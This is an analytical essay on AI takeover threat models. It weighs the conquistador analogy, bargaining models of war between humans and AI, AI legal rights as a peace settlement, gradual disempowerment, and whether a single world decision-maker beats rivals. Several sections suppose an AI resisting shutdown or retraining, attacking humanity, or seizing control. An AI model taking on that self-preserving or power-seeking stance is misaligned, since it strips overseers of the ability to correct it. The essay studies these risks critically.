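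Kokotajlo applied each lesson to AI. An AI might not need any new physical technology if it had better software for piloting drones, breaking into computers and persuading people. It could start out knowing little about the world if it learned quickly, and several AIs might take over while competing fiercely among themselves. He added that the cases proved nothing about AI, although he found them suggestive. By "successful" he meant that the conquerors had achieved their goals, not that the results were good.

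In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described a military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A small force does not have to beat everyone at once, because each victory brings new allies for the next battle. An army that grows from 500 to 100,000 has doubled fewer than eight times.

### Disease, allies and the choice of cases

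The most common objection was that European diseases, especially smallpox, were the main reason the conquerors succeeded. Kokotajlo at first partly accepted this and added the words "In times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion. He withdrew that qualification after reading three long histories of the period.

Before reading the first of these, William Prescott's nineteenth-century account of Mexico and Peru, he wrote down his predictions. He was 80% confident he would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without smallpox, and he later decided he had been right. Cortés had ruled through the captive emperor for months before smallpox arrived, and the epidemic killed his allies as well as his enemies. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks disease explains the whole conquest. But if his chance was just over 10%, Cortés would still usually have lost, and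 the figure is one reader's judgement about something that did not happen.

Kokotajlo also argued that the exact death toll made little difference. If a small force can defeat a society 10,000 times its size, and disease kills 90% of that society, the force has still defeated one 1,000 times its size. Matthew Barnett, one of his critics, thought that a society that had lost 90% of its people would barely function, since its chain of command would be in ruins. The 90% figure both men used belongs to a later date. Mexico's population may have fallen by about that much over the century after the conquest, but Tenochtitlan fell about a year after the first epidemic, and its defenders were organised enough to hold out for months.

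The allies are a bigger difficulty. By Kokotajlo's own numbers, Spaniards were only about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. A commenter on the talk, citing the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, pointed out that the peoples of Mexico were hostile to one another and looked for allies of their own. The city-state of Tlaxcala, for example, was fighting its old enemy with Spanish help. After the victory, the Spanish ruled through local elites for years and kept the existing system of tribute. So it is misleading to say that 500 men defeated an empire, although a few hundred did end up in power after a war among much larger groups.

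Kokotajlo accepted that the allies were vital and built them into his argument. He suggested imagining a conflict between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, instead of one between humans and robots. The side with the advisers would win, and by the end the advisers would somehow be giving the orders. This is more plausible than an AI beating everyone single-handed, but the outcome then depends on whether enough people would side with an AI, which historians of Mexico cannot tell us.

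Kokotajlo relied on Afonso to show that neither plague nor civil war was necessary for conquest. But Afonso conquered much less than Cortés or Pizarro. He failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513, and secured Hormuz only in 1515. Without Aden, the Portuguese could not close the Red Sea, and spices kept reaching the Mediterranean through it. Kokotajlo's clearest example without an epidemic is therefore the capture of a chain of ports, since the two empires conquered in his other examples both had epidemics.

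He denied choosing his cases to fit his argument. He said he had known only about Cortés and Pizarro when he predicted that there would be a third such conqueror, and he then found Afonso. The Aztec and Inca empires were also the two largest in the Americas, so he had not picked two successes from a long list of attempts on great empires. When someone asked about failures, he estimated that between six and twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four of them reached Mexico alive. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697, perhaps because the Maya had no single emperor to kidnap.

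These failures are consistent with the claim that such conquests are "occasionally" possible. But estimating how often a small force with a moderate advantage succeeds requires counting the failures as well as the three victories.

Kokotajlo thought that experience had mattered as much as weapons in these victories, which also suggests a difference from an AI takeover. Pizarro had met Cortés and copied his methods, whereas the Incas had never heard of the Aztecs' defeat. An AI would have no experience of taking over a world, though Kokotajlo suggested that greater intelligence might substitute for it. Humans, unlike the Incas, have had some warning, since they have been reading stories about hostile machines for a century.

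### What a conquest story can show

Cortés is a good counterexample to the claim that no force can take over unless it begins with more power than everyone else combined. But his story gives no reason to think that an AI would want to take over. The conquistadors wanted gold, land and rank, as many Spaniards did, and their motives are not evidence about an AI's.

Conquest stories also appear in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The book also relies heavily on invented parables, and critics have complained that these stand in for evidence. The complaint is justified when the question is how likely something is, because the writer of a parable decides how it ends. Parables are more useful for showing that people can be defeated in ways they can't imagine. An Aztec who had never seen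 a cannon could not have listed the ways the Spanish might win, and would have been wrong to conclude that there were none. But the same could be said of any stranger, including a harmless one, so the parable has to come with separate reasons for thinking that AI is dangerous.

The comparison also carries a moral judgement. Humanity takes the place of the Aztecs and Incas, and almost everyone now thinks that what happened to them was wrong. Some people thought so at the time, including the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria. He argued in 1539 that the peoples of the Americas had been the true owners of their lands and true rulers of their communities, and that neither the pope nor the emperor had any right to give these away. His argument did not depend on how strong either side was, so if it is sound, an AI that seized the world would not gain a right to rule by winning, however intelligent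 it was.

Comparing an AI takeover to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs does not justify doing whatever it takes to stop one. In 1519 the Aztecs could not be sure whether Cortés was an invader or an ambassador, though readers who know how the story ends may conclude that they should have killed him on the road to the capital. Attacking all powerful strangers would have saved the Aztecs from Cortés, but it would also have meant attacking people who came only to trade. The comparison also leaves out the relationship between makers and what they make, which would matter in the case of AI, since the Aztecs did not build the Spaniards and had no say in what they wanted.

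### Must the stronger side fight?

Many disputes between unequal parties end without a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why any disputes end in war. War destroys things both sides could have shared, so there should normally be a peaceful division both would prefer.

Suppose two people can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. Either can choose to fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20). Any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than a fight.

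The same reasoning works when one side is stronger. Let everything in dispute between an AI and humanity be worth 1, and let p be the probability that the AI would win a war. Whoever won, the AI would lose a and humanity would lose b from the fighting, so war is worth p − a to the AI and 1 − p − b to humanity. A peaceful settlement that gives the AI a share x is better for the AI than war if x is above p − a, and better for humanity if x is below p + b. As long as war causes some losses, p − a is below p + b, and any x between them is better for both sides than war. This assumes that the two sides agree about p, can divide what is in dispute, and are not risk-seeking. Yudkowsky's unfriendly AI, which valued trade at 10 and takeover at 1,000, was not offered such a settlement.

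So a stronger party need not fight, but the peace may be bad for the weaker one. If the AI would win with probability 0.99 and would lose 0.05 from the war itself, it will refuse any share below 0.94, which leaves humanity at most 6%. If humanity would lose 0.1 from the war, its expected value from fighting is below zero, so it would prefer even total surrender and may get nothing. As the AI's probability of winning approaches 1 and its losses from war approach 0, the most humanity can get also approaches zero.

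Whether 6% would be a disaster depends on what is being divided. If AI had opened up the solar system's resources, 6% of them could make everyone far richer than they are now, but 6% of the Earth's farmland would mean famine. The model gives the terms on which two sides would avoid a war, and it was never meant for judging whether those terms are just.

### Why a deal may fail

Fearon found two main ways rational opponents can miss a deal that would suit both. One is that they disagree about who would win and have reasons to hide what they know. If both people in the $100 example are certain of victory, each expects to gain $80 by fighting, and no split can satisfy them. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake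 by revealing its plan of attack, because the plan would then no longer have worked.

The other problem, which matters most for a fast takeoff, is that a side may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. Suppose that humanity and an AI are evenly matched today, so that p is 0.5, and that a war would reduce humanity's payoff by 0.1. Fighting now is worth 40% of everything to humanity. If humanity waits until p has risen to 0.99, it can expect 6% at best. It is therefore tempted to start a preventive war, an attack on a rising rival while there is still a chance of winning.

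To avoid being attacked while it is weak, the AI might offer generous terms. It could even give humanity everything until the balance of power shifts. If a fraction s of the total value comes after the shift, peace is worth at most (1 − s) + 0.06s to humanity, which is less than 0.4 when s is above about 64%. If the shift comes within months and the future lasts for centuries, nearly all the value comes after the shift, and no offer the AI can make today is big enough. A promise to remain generous afterwards would solve the problem if anyone could enforce it.

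In Fearon's analysis, the declining side attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept", even if it does not expect its rival ever to attack. His example is German leaders' fear of Russia's growing strength in 1914. Russia might have liked to promise Austria that it would show restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it had become stronger. Fearon thought this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself. The fear may help explain a preventive attack, but it does not settle whether the attack is permissible.

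The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), argues that both problems would be unusually severe between humans and AIs. Test scores do not translate into a probability of military victory, and there has never been a war of this kind to learn from. People who see AI as a docile tool may put their own chance of winning at 100% and so see no reason to bargain. The balance of power could shift very quickly if AIs improved themselves. Some of the most obvious compromises would shift it too. An AI that agreed to a reliable off-switch would lose much of its power to defend the rest of the deal, as would humans who agreed to let the AI improve itself.

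An off-switch is also hard to divide, because either it works or it does not. Fearon noted that people can often divide such things indirectly, for instance by drawing lots. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. Two sides might both prefer a lottery to a war, but the lottery works only if the loser accepts the result.

Goldstein's third worry is that a war between humans and AIs might be hard to limit. Human armies have sometimes observed limits that both sides recognise, such as a border, a river or a ban on poison gas. These work partly because each side has something similar to lose. AIs might have no civilians or cities, and their data centres might be in the middle of human cities. In Goldstein's illustrative game, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side shows restraint, it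 gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by showing restraint only if the other is more likely than not to do the same, which is hard to expect without familiar limits.

He suggests better measurement of AI capabilities, a cap on their growth, and even a territory for AIs, perhaps in Antarctica, which would give humans and AIs a border to fight over or respect. Fearon's model best supports the cap, because it directly addresses the shift in power. Fearon pointed out that a rising state can benefit from limiting its own strength if this prevents an attack. An AI that understood its position might accept a cap for the same reason, provided that it could not grow in secret.

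All this applies only to AIs about as powerful as humans. Goldstein says that models of strategic conflict don't apply when one side is far stronger, as when a person steps on an anthill. When he posted an introduction to the paper online under the same title, a commenter objected that he had always pictured an AI catastrophe as being like a hurricane or an asteroid, which nobody can negotiate with. The objection is right about an AI that can win without losing anything, but it is weaker for the period before that, when an AI might still need people's factories and electricity and could gain or lose by dealing with them.

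### AI rights as a peace settlement

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes using that period to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. It compares this to the treatment of corporations, which already have these rights although they are not human and pursue their own goals. The purpose is to protect humans, and the argument does not require that AIs can suffer or that people owe them anything.

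Under current law an AI is property, and its owner may retrain or delete it at will. An AI with goals of its own would expect this and have reason to resist. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side can attack or ignore the other. Attacks include humans shutting down or retraining an AI, and an AI trying to disempower humanity. If both attack, each gets a payoff of 1,000. If both ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

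A right not to be switched off would not solve this, they argue, because people could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew stronger. A contract not to fight would not solve it either, because a successful attack might leave no court in which to sue. But courts can enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

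That number is less reassuring than it looks, because an attack in the model ends the game and replaces everything the players have earned so far with the payoff for attacking. In reality, an AI that had traded for years could attack and keep its earnings. It would compare the payoff of 5,000 for attacking with the value of the trades still to come, so peace would require at least 1,667 future trades at every point. The model also ignores the chance that the relationship will end for some other reason. If that chance is above 0.06% between one trade and the next, the expected value of all future trade falls below 5,000.

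Trust matters too, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Once trade is valuable enough, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as it did for the two developers in the somewhat steep landscape. If we treat this as a single choice and V is the value of lasting peace, cooperating is better if the probability that the other side will cooperate is above 1,000/(V − 4,000).

| Trades expected | Value of lasting peace | Confidence needed in the other side |
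|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

At the paper's break-even point, almost any doubt would be enough to start a war, but a few thousand more trades make peace much more secure. This supports its general idea that a long and profitable relationship gives both sides something to protect. Because the payoffs are invented, we don't know how long or how profitable the relationship would be in practice.

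Fearon's example of two gunslingers gives a reason for caution. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and repeated dealings cannot make them cooperate because a dead man cannot punish anyone for breaking an agreement. Salib and Goldstein avoid this result by assuming that each side comes to value trade above killing the other. Their argument depends on whether that assumption holds for an AI that keeps getting stronger.

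Salib and Goldstein think it could hold for a long time because of comparative advantage. Even if an AI were better than people at every task, its time and computing power would be limited, so it might gain by paying people to look after its data centres while it did more valuable work. But even an AI that gains from trading with people could gain more by using the energy and land that keep them alive. Salib and Goldstein concede this. They also concede that if an AI were so powerful that it could attack with almost no loss to itself, people would die whether or not it had rights.

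The history of conquest offers some evidence on both sides. The Spanish broke treaties with their local allies once they needed them less, but still treated the Tlaxcalans better than other peoples after the war. The British East India Company is a more worrying example, because it was a corporation with the kind of rights Salib and Goldstein have in mind. It came to Bengal to trade. In 1757 its commander, Robert Clive, conspired with a general on the other side and won the Battle of Plassey, and by 1765 the company was collecting Bengal's taxes. Trade had given it allies, money and a reason to interfere in local politics.

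Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights only on the condition that they don't use their wealth to increase their ability to harm people. The East India Company's directors similarly told Clive to stay out of politics, and he disobeyed. Such a condition protects people only while someone is strong enough to enforce it, so the proposal works best combined with a limit on how fast AIs gain power.

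### Losing control without an attack

Peaceful trade could also end human control without a battle like Plassey. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI improves step by step and no AI plots against anyone, but people still permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government.

The argument begins with why these systems serve people at all, however imperfectly. People steer the systems on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence because the systems cannot run without them. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the customer earns money doing something else. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy and wages around 60%. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages will shrink,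 and so will the spending power that comes from them.

Competition pushes everyone toward replacing people with AI. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that does not. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less need to keep its citizens productive or content. People could try to protect their economic position through politics, but the companies that gain from replacing them would spend part of the proceeds on politics too. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough, because the designers face the same pressures.

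They distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy. For example, if people control 70 units of a 100-unit economy, and later 140 units of a 2,000-unit economy, they are twice as rich but their share has fallen from 70% to 7%. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, which might happen if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy. If the things people buy tripled in price, their 140 units would buy less than 47 did before, leaving them poorer than when they had 70.

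Parts of this are speculative. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while companies and governments still needed human labour, people would keep much of their leverage. Voters could also tax AI companies heavily and share out the proceeds while they still had the power. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be difficult and say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, but they have not shown that it is impossible.

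An AI takeover without violence would be morally different from a military conquest. Nobody would have been killed or enslaved, and there might be no conqueror to blame. Each step might even look like a free choice, but people can agree to every step without agreeing to the result. Suppose the families in a village sell their fields one at a time to the same buyer, each for a fair price. In the end they are all tenants, and the buyer decides who may live there. No family agreed to that, and each might have refused to sell if it had known what the others would do. Competition between companies makes the choice even less free, because a company that holds out may go bankrupt.

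Defenders of such an outcome could reply that most people have little influence over the economy or the state today, and that many would gladly give up that influence for twice the income. This is a serious point as long as the disempowerment remains relative. Kulveit and colleagues regard the loss as enormous even if living standards never fall, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends it chose. People who care mainly about comfort and safety may disagree, but they too have a reason to worry, because they could not defend their comfort if the systems that provided it began to change.

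In this respect, a peaceful loss of control could leave people worse off than some conquests have. The Spanish needed the peoples of Mexico and Peru to farm, mine and pay tribute, so they had to leave them some land and some of their own institutions. An economy that ran without human labour would not depend on people in this way. People might reasonably consent to live in such an economy if they decided together, knew what they were giving up, and could still reverse the decision. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe meets none of these conditions.

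## Is a world under one decision-maker better than a world of rivals?

Rivals often miss bargains that would benefit them both because nobody can make the stronger one keep its word. A single decision-maker could enforce such bargains, and its defenders rely mainly on this argument. But it could also enforce a bad decision everywhere, with nobody outside to correct it.

### Four problems for a world of rivals

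Bostrom lists four problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. The powers may enter arms races, which are costly even if no war follows. They may race to colonise space and use up most of what they reach. One of them may gain a decisive advantage and take nearly everything. Competition may also gradually change people, or their software successors, into something not worth becoming.

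Bostrom's concern about inequality supports a singleton only if everyone agrees to it early. Suppose ten states each have a one-in-ten chance of winning everything. Before the race, all ten might accept a guaranteed tenth, because a tenth of a vast fortune would cover almost anything a state now wants. After the race, the winner has no reason to share, and any singleton it set up could be a dictatorship, as unequal as a world can get.

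The worry about evolution is that competition favours whatever spreads fastest. For example, two kinds of software worker might start out in equal numbers. One kind spends everything it earns on making copies of itself and doubles every year. The other spends part of its income on music and friendship and grows by 80% a year. After fifty years, the second kind would make up about one worker in 200, even if nobody had attacked it. A singleton could prevent this by taxing or limiting copying. Competition may also favour people with simple goals, who can hand their affairs to each new AI at once, while people with complicated values stop to check that the AI shares those values. The pressure is weaker where defence is much easier than attack, because a community that nobody can conquer can keep living as it likes even as its share of the population shrinks.

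### Burning the cosmic commons

The argument about space comes from *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), which models how advanced civilisations would spread and what astronomers should expect to see. In the model, space is nearly empty, with a few "oases" such as stars. A probe, called a seed, lands at an oasis and starts a colony, which grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. Nobody can enforce property rights in an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever arrives first. The colonists differ in what they want, and no authority coordinates them.

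Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and A the number that must set out for one to survive the journey. At the frontier, where almost every oasis is still empty, each colony founds G = N/A new colonies on average. If a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in ten survives, it founds 100 colonies. A neighbour that launches a little earlier or flies a little faster will lose more seeds, but it will still found more than one colony, and its descendants will reach the next oases first. Others can then overtake them in the same way. The frontier stops speeding up only when G has fallen to 1, because any further haste would make the leaders die out. At that point, 999 of the 1,000 seeds fail and the survivor replaces its parent a little further out.

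The waste consists of the lost seeds and everything the colony used to make them. Hanson also calculated how much colonists would spend on tougher seeds. If the danger is the same in every light year and only one plain seed in a trillion survives the trip, a seed that faces half the danger has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. A colony would therefore spend up to a million times as many resources on it. This spending helps the colonists stay at the front of the expansion but gives them nothing they can enjoy.

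Colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, so Hanson expects them to hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. In his model, much of the starlight and matter would remain, but hardly anyone would stay to use it.

Even sensible colonists would hurry in this model. They might all prefer a slower expansion, but any who slowed down alone would lose the next oasis. An authority that assigned the oases in advance would remove the reason to hurry. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the behaviour of humanity's descendants in space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era, so he did not regard the waste as inevitable.

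The result also needs many generations of colonists for selection to work. *Space races*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts Hanson's short hops between oases with a model of long-range colonisation that takes few generations and uses limited resources. Colonists with better aims might also keep up with the leaders by expanding as fast as anyone and building good societies only when no empty oases were left. If their extra instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. The race would eventually end, because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach. But these colonists would have to keep the same purpose for billions of years, and they would still devote a lot of resources to speed until the race was over.

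### Atrocities that nobody can stop

Yudkowsky used Hanson's model in *Singletons Rule OK* and wrote that, to him, the future without a singleton was the "obviously abhorrent" one. He argued that if many agents could each attack any other, they would spend huge resources on defence and deterrence, and most would end up as the kind of frontier colonists Hanson described.

Yudkowsky's second objection was about cruelty. He imagined a serial killer's descendant who owned a star's worth of computers, ran an enormous number of captive minds on them, and had defences strong enough to keep out every rescuer. Any world that successfully forbids slavery or child abuse must be able to stop people from doing certain things with what they own, and Yudkowsky wanted that protection to reach everywhere.

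A commenter answered that a hundred concerned neighbours could aim giant lasers at the killer and make "an offer he can't refuse". Yudkowsky asked how they would know what was happening inside. Shulman added that punishing wrongdoers takes resources, so competition would eliminate colonists who did it. The commenter replied that the punishers could seize some of the killer's resources, and that a healthy society could require everyone to account for roughly how they used their own resources.

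By then the disagreement had become partly about what counts as a singleton. Neighbours who inspect one another and jointly enforce a rule come close to Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, which he counts as a singleton. The commenter thought that people already live in a singleton under such a broad definition. Yudkowsky's conclusion was also weaker than his title. He thought a satisfactory future needed, "if not a singleton", certain stable properties that held everywhere. A universal ban on torture, backed by inspections, would be one such property, and it would leave most other decisions to separate powers.

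Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose what kind, but he feared the war that creating one might require. Shulman suspected that the two men's values differed as well. Hanson seemed to care more about the total number of lives, and competition might produce more lives than a singleton that limited the population.

Shulman's own argument began from moral uncertainty. People who do not yet know what makes a future good should keep their options open, and a singleton can dissolve itself, whereas nobody can recall replicators that have already left. This is a good reason to delay colonisation but a weaker reason to want a singleton, because the ability to step down is useful only if the ruler is willing to use it, and the worst rulers are probably the least willing. A treaty that delayed colonisation would keep the same options open.

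### All the eggs in one basket

Bostrom writes that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad. He lists several things that limit the damage from a badly run state in a divided world. Competitors may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, technology from elsewhere gradually reaches it, and the example of more successful societies can inspire reform or revolution.

Several of these forces acted on East Germany. Around three million people left for the West before the government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and many who stayed could see on Western television how West Germans lived. Tens of thousands more escaped after Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, and the Wall opened two months later. A world state with East Germany's institutions would have had no foreign country for its people to escape to or see on television.

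These forces are unreliable, though. North Korea has lasted for more than seventy years next to a far richer South Korea. Invasion, the most direct remedy, kills people and often fails to produce a better government. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might preserve a variety of societies. Its inhabitants could compare ways of life and perhaps move between them, but no region could rescue the others if the central power turned against them all.

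Past tyrannies have ended, and *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), by the economist Bryan Caplan, asks what might make one last. Nazi Germany lost a war, but the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened from within after Stalin and Mao died and less committed successors took over. The visible success of freer countries also discouraged the people running such regimes. Under a totalitarian world government, there would be no freer countries to compare it with. If it could also extend its leaders' lives and screen officials for loyalty, it might avoid the succession problem. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that such a government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

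Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman went further in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), arguing that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed goals, and run institutions that competently pursued them, for millions and perhaps trillions of years. An AI need not grow old or hand power to a successor. It can store its goals in many places and compare the copies to find errors. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year, independently of the others, and the system resets every copy each year to match the majority. With three copies, the chance that most are wrong in a given year is about one in 3,400. With nine, it is about one in 80 million. AI police and soldiers could deal with human opponents, as long as no outside power was strong enough to interfere.

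Lock-in could also do good, for example by making a ban on slavery permanent. It could happen without a singleton, since a wave of replicators would be just as hard to reverse. The special danger of a singleton is that a few people could permanently decide everyone's future before they understood what they were choosing. Shulman points out that a singleton could dissolve itself, but also that the same technology would let it avoid ever doing so.

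### Does absolute power corrupt?

The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." A commenter on Yudkowsky's post applied this to every kind of singleton, arguing that a single ruler would become corrupt and a ruling group would fight over control. Even a democratic singleton would need someone to write its first constitution, and that person might accept the chance to be king, which George Washington turned down. The commenter preferred "contending powers and lots of incidental casualties", because a tyrant would eventually seize control of any singleton and freedom might never return.

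Yudkowsky replied that Acton's rule describes a human tendency, which designers could easily leave out of a friendly AI. He admitted that building such an AI would be hard, and so would trusting the people who set it up. His reply answers Acton only once someone has built the AI well. The builders are human and would hold enormous power just before they handed it to the AI. Yudkowsky was also thinking of an AI designed from scratch, whereas today's developers train AIs on human writing, which is full of ambition and revenge.

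Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, defends even a single human ruler in control of artificial superintelligence (ASI). He accepts that powerful people have done terrible things, but blames fear, competition and ignorance more than power itself. Most monarchs risked death if they lost the throne, needed their subjects' labour, and had advisers with reasons to lie to them. For example, a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A ruler with an obedient, honest superintelligence would be safe, would need nobody's labour and could ask it for the truth. Making everyone rich would cost such a ruler almost nothing. Herd concludes that secure power "probably purifies" most people over time, and puts the chance of a good or very good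 outcome at 90–99%.

One reader answered that this sounded like "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader argued that people who hurt others for a small profit are already bad, and that removing the profit does not make them good. Herd replied that most people feel more empathy than sadism, and that this would be enough once people no longer profited from cruelty.

Herd has a point about incentives, but one of his own examples counts against it. King Leopold II of Belgium was rich and in no danger from the people of the Congo, yet his agents brutalised them for rubber because he wanted more wealth. A ruler who wanted more galaxies or more worshippers would also have something to gain from other people. Herd admits that leaders attract flatterers and tend to stick to bad decisions, and that a ruler might order the AI to flatter too. His percentages are guesses, since nobody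 has held such power before. He would prefer to delay superintelligence, and thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person.

Herd's case also rests on the danger of the alternative. If many people had AIs that could invent new weapons, defenders would have to stop every one of those weapons. With twenty such weapons and an independent 95% chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping them all is only about 36%. Preventing their development might require surveillance of every laboratory and factory, which would give whoever ran it the concentrated power that people had hoped to avoid. But defenders would also have AIs and would probably outnumber the attackers, so the odds might be better than Herd fears.

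### Comparing the two with numbers

A simple comparison shows how much depends on what people value. Suppose all reachable resources are worth 1 if someone uses them well. A singleton uses them all well with probability 0.5, and otherwise achieves nothing of value. In the world of rivals, good owners hold half the resources, but every owner wastes 40% of their share on defence and racing.

If value rises in proportion to the resources used well, the singleton scores 0.5 on average, and the rivals score 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Someone who thinks twice as many happy people are twice as good would count value this way.

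Now suppose that value rises with the square root of the resources used well, so that a quarter of the resources produces half the possible value. The singleton still scores 0.5, because it achieves either everything or nothing. The rivals now score √0.3, or about 0.55, which is better than the singleton.

Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to want a singleton, because one thinks the last galaxy adds as much value as the first and the other does not. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* sorts ethical theories by how value grows with resources, and in some of them it grows faster than resources do. If value is proportional to resources, a coin toss for everything is as good as a guaranteed half, so staking everything on one decision-maker is no objection in itself, and the choice depends on how much is wasted. If value grows with the square root of resources,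 a guaranteed 30% is better than the coin toss, just as many people would take $300,000 over an even chance of $1 million. To beat that guaranteed 30%, a singleton needs more than a 30% chance of being good on the proportional view and more than about 55% on the square-root view.

| Assumption | Singleton | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Value proportional to resources used well | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Value rises with the square root | 0.50 | 0.55 |
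| Square root, and rivals waste 60% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Square root, and rivals are either all good or all bad | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Square root, and a bad singleton has a 25% chance of giving way to rivals | 0.57 | 0.55 |

The last three rows show how easily a world of rivals can lose its advantage. Many powers are a safeguard only if they don't all fail in the same way. If every rival used the same flawed AI, for example, they could all fail together. Shulman's point about dissolving a singleton also matters, since even a modest chance that a bad one would dissolve is enough to make the singleton the better option again.

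The 40% figure is an assumption. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that military spending took about 2.5% of world output in 2024, whereas colonists at Hanson's frontier would spend nearly everything on keeping up. The comparison also scores a bad singleton at 0, the same as an empty universe. If a bad singleton filled the universe with suffering and scored −10, a 5% chance of that outcome and a 95% chance of a perfect one would average 0.45. If the chance of the bad outcome were 10%, the average would be −0.1. A world of rivals could also contain torturers, but each would control only part of it.

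### Trade between people with different values

This comparison assumes that the rivals never trade, so it may understate what they could achieve. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill examine such trade in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They assume that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one, and ask how humanity might still reach that range.

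Even a global dictator might do well if people with power worked out what is good and then pursued it. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not think this likely, though a surprising number of people who read early drafts did. A dictator with a superintelligent adviser might never ask it what is good, or might dislike the answer. Two people who reflected honestly from different starting points could also reach different conclusions.

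Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and each would get nearly everything it wanted. This works only if someone with the right values has something to trade, so they count concentrated power as an obstacle. If one person in a hundred has the right values and rulers are chosen at random, there is a 1% chance that a single ruler has them. With ten rulers, the chance that at least one has them is about 10%, and with a thousand it is almost 100%.

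In the numerical comparison, good owners and other owners each have 30% of the original resources after the waste. If the good owners could persuade the others to use two-thirds of their share well, 50% of the original resources would be used well, and the rivals would match the singleton even on the proportional view.

Trade helps least, however, when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. Two groups that each want every galaxy devoted to a different god have little to offer each other. Dispersed power also makes threats possible. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless a person who does care hands over resources. If suffering counts for more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could ruin a future. Under majority rule, a majority might also ban something it hardly cares about but a minority values enormously.

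Coordination may matter more than the number of people in charge. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Each person may prefer to spend money on private pleasures, even though all would be better off if everyone paid for the shared cause. Suppose 1,000 people have one unit of money each. A unit spent on private pleasures is worth 10 to the person who spends it, while a unit spent on the cause is worth 0.05 to each of the 1,000. Acting alone, they all choose private pleasures and get 10 each. If they all agree to fund the cause, they get 50 each. A single ruler with the same tastes and all the money would get 10,000 from private pleasures and only 50 from the cause, so would never fund it.

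A very rich ruler might grow tired of private pleasures and become more generous, but billionaires' behaviour gives only limited reason to expect this. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. In the example, the best result comes when many people's preferences all count and those people can make a binding agreement. Such an agreement could come from a treaty or from a singleton that its inhabitants control.

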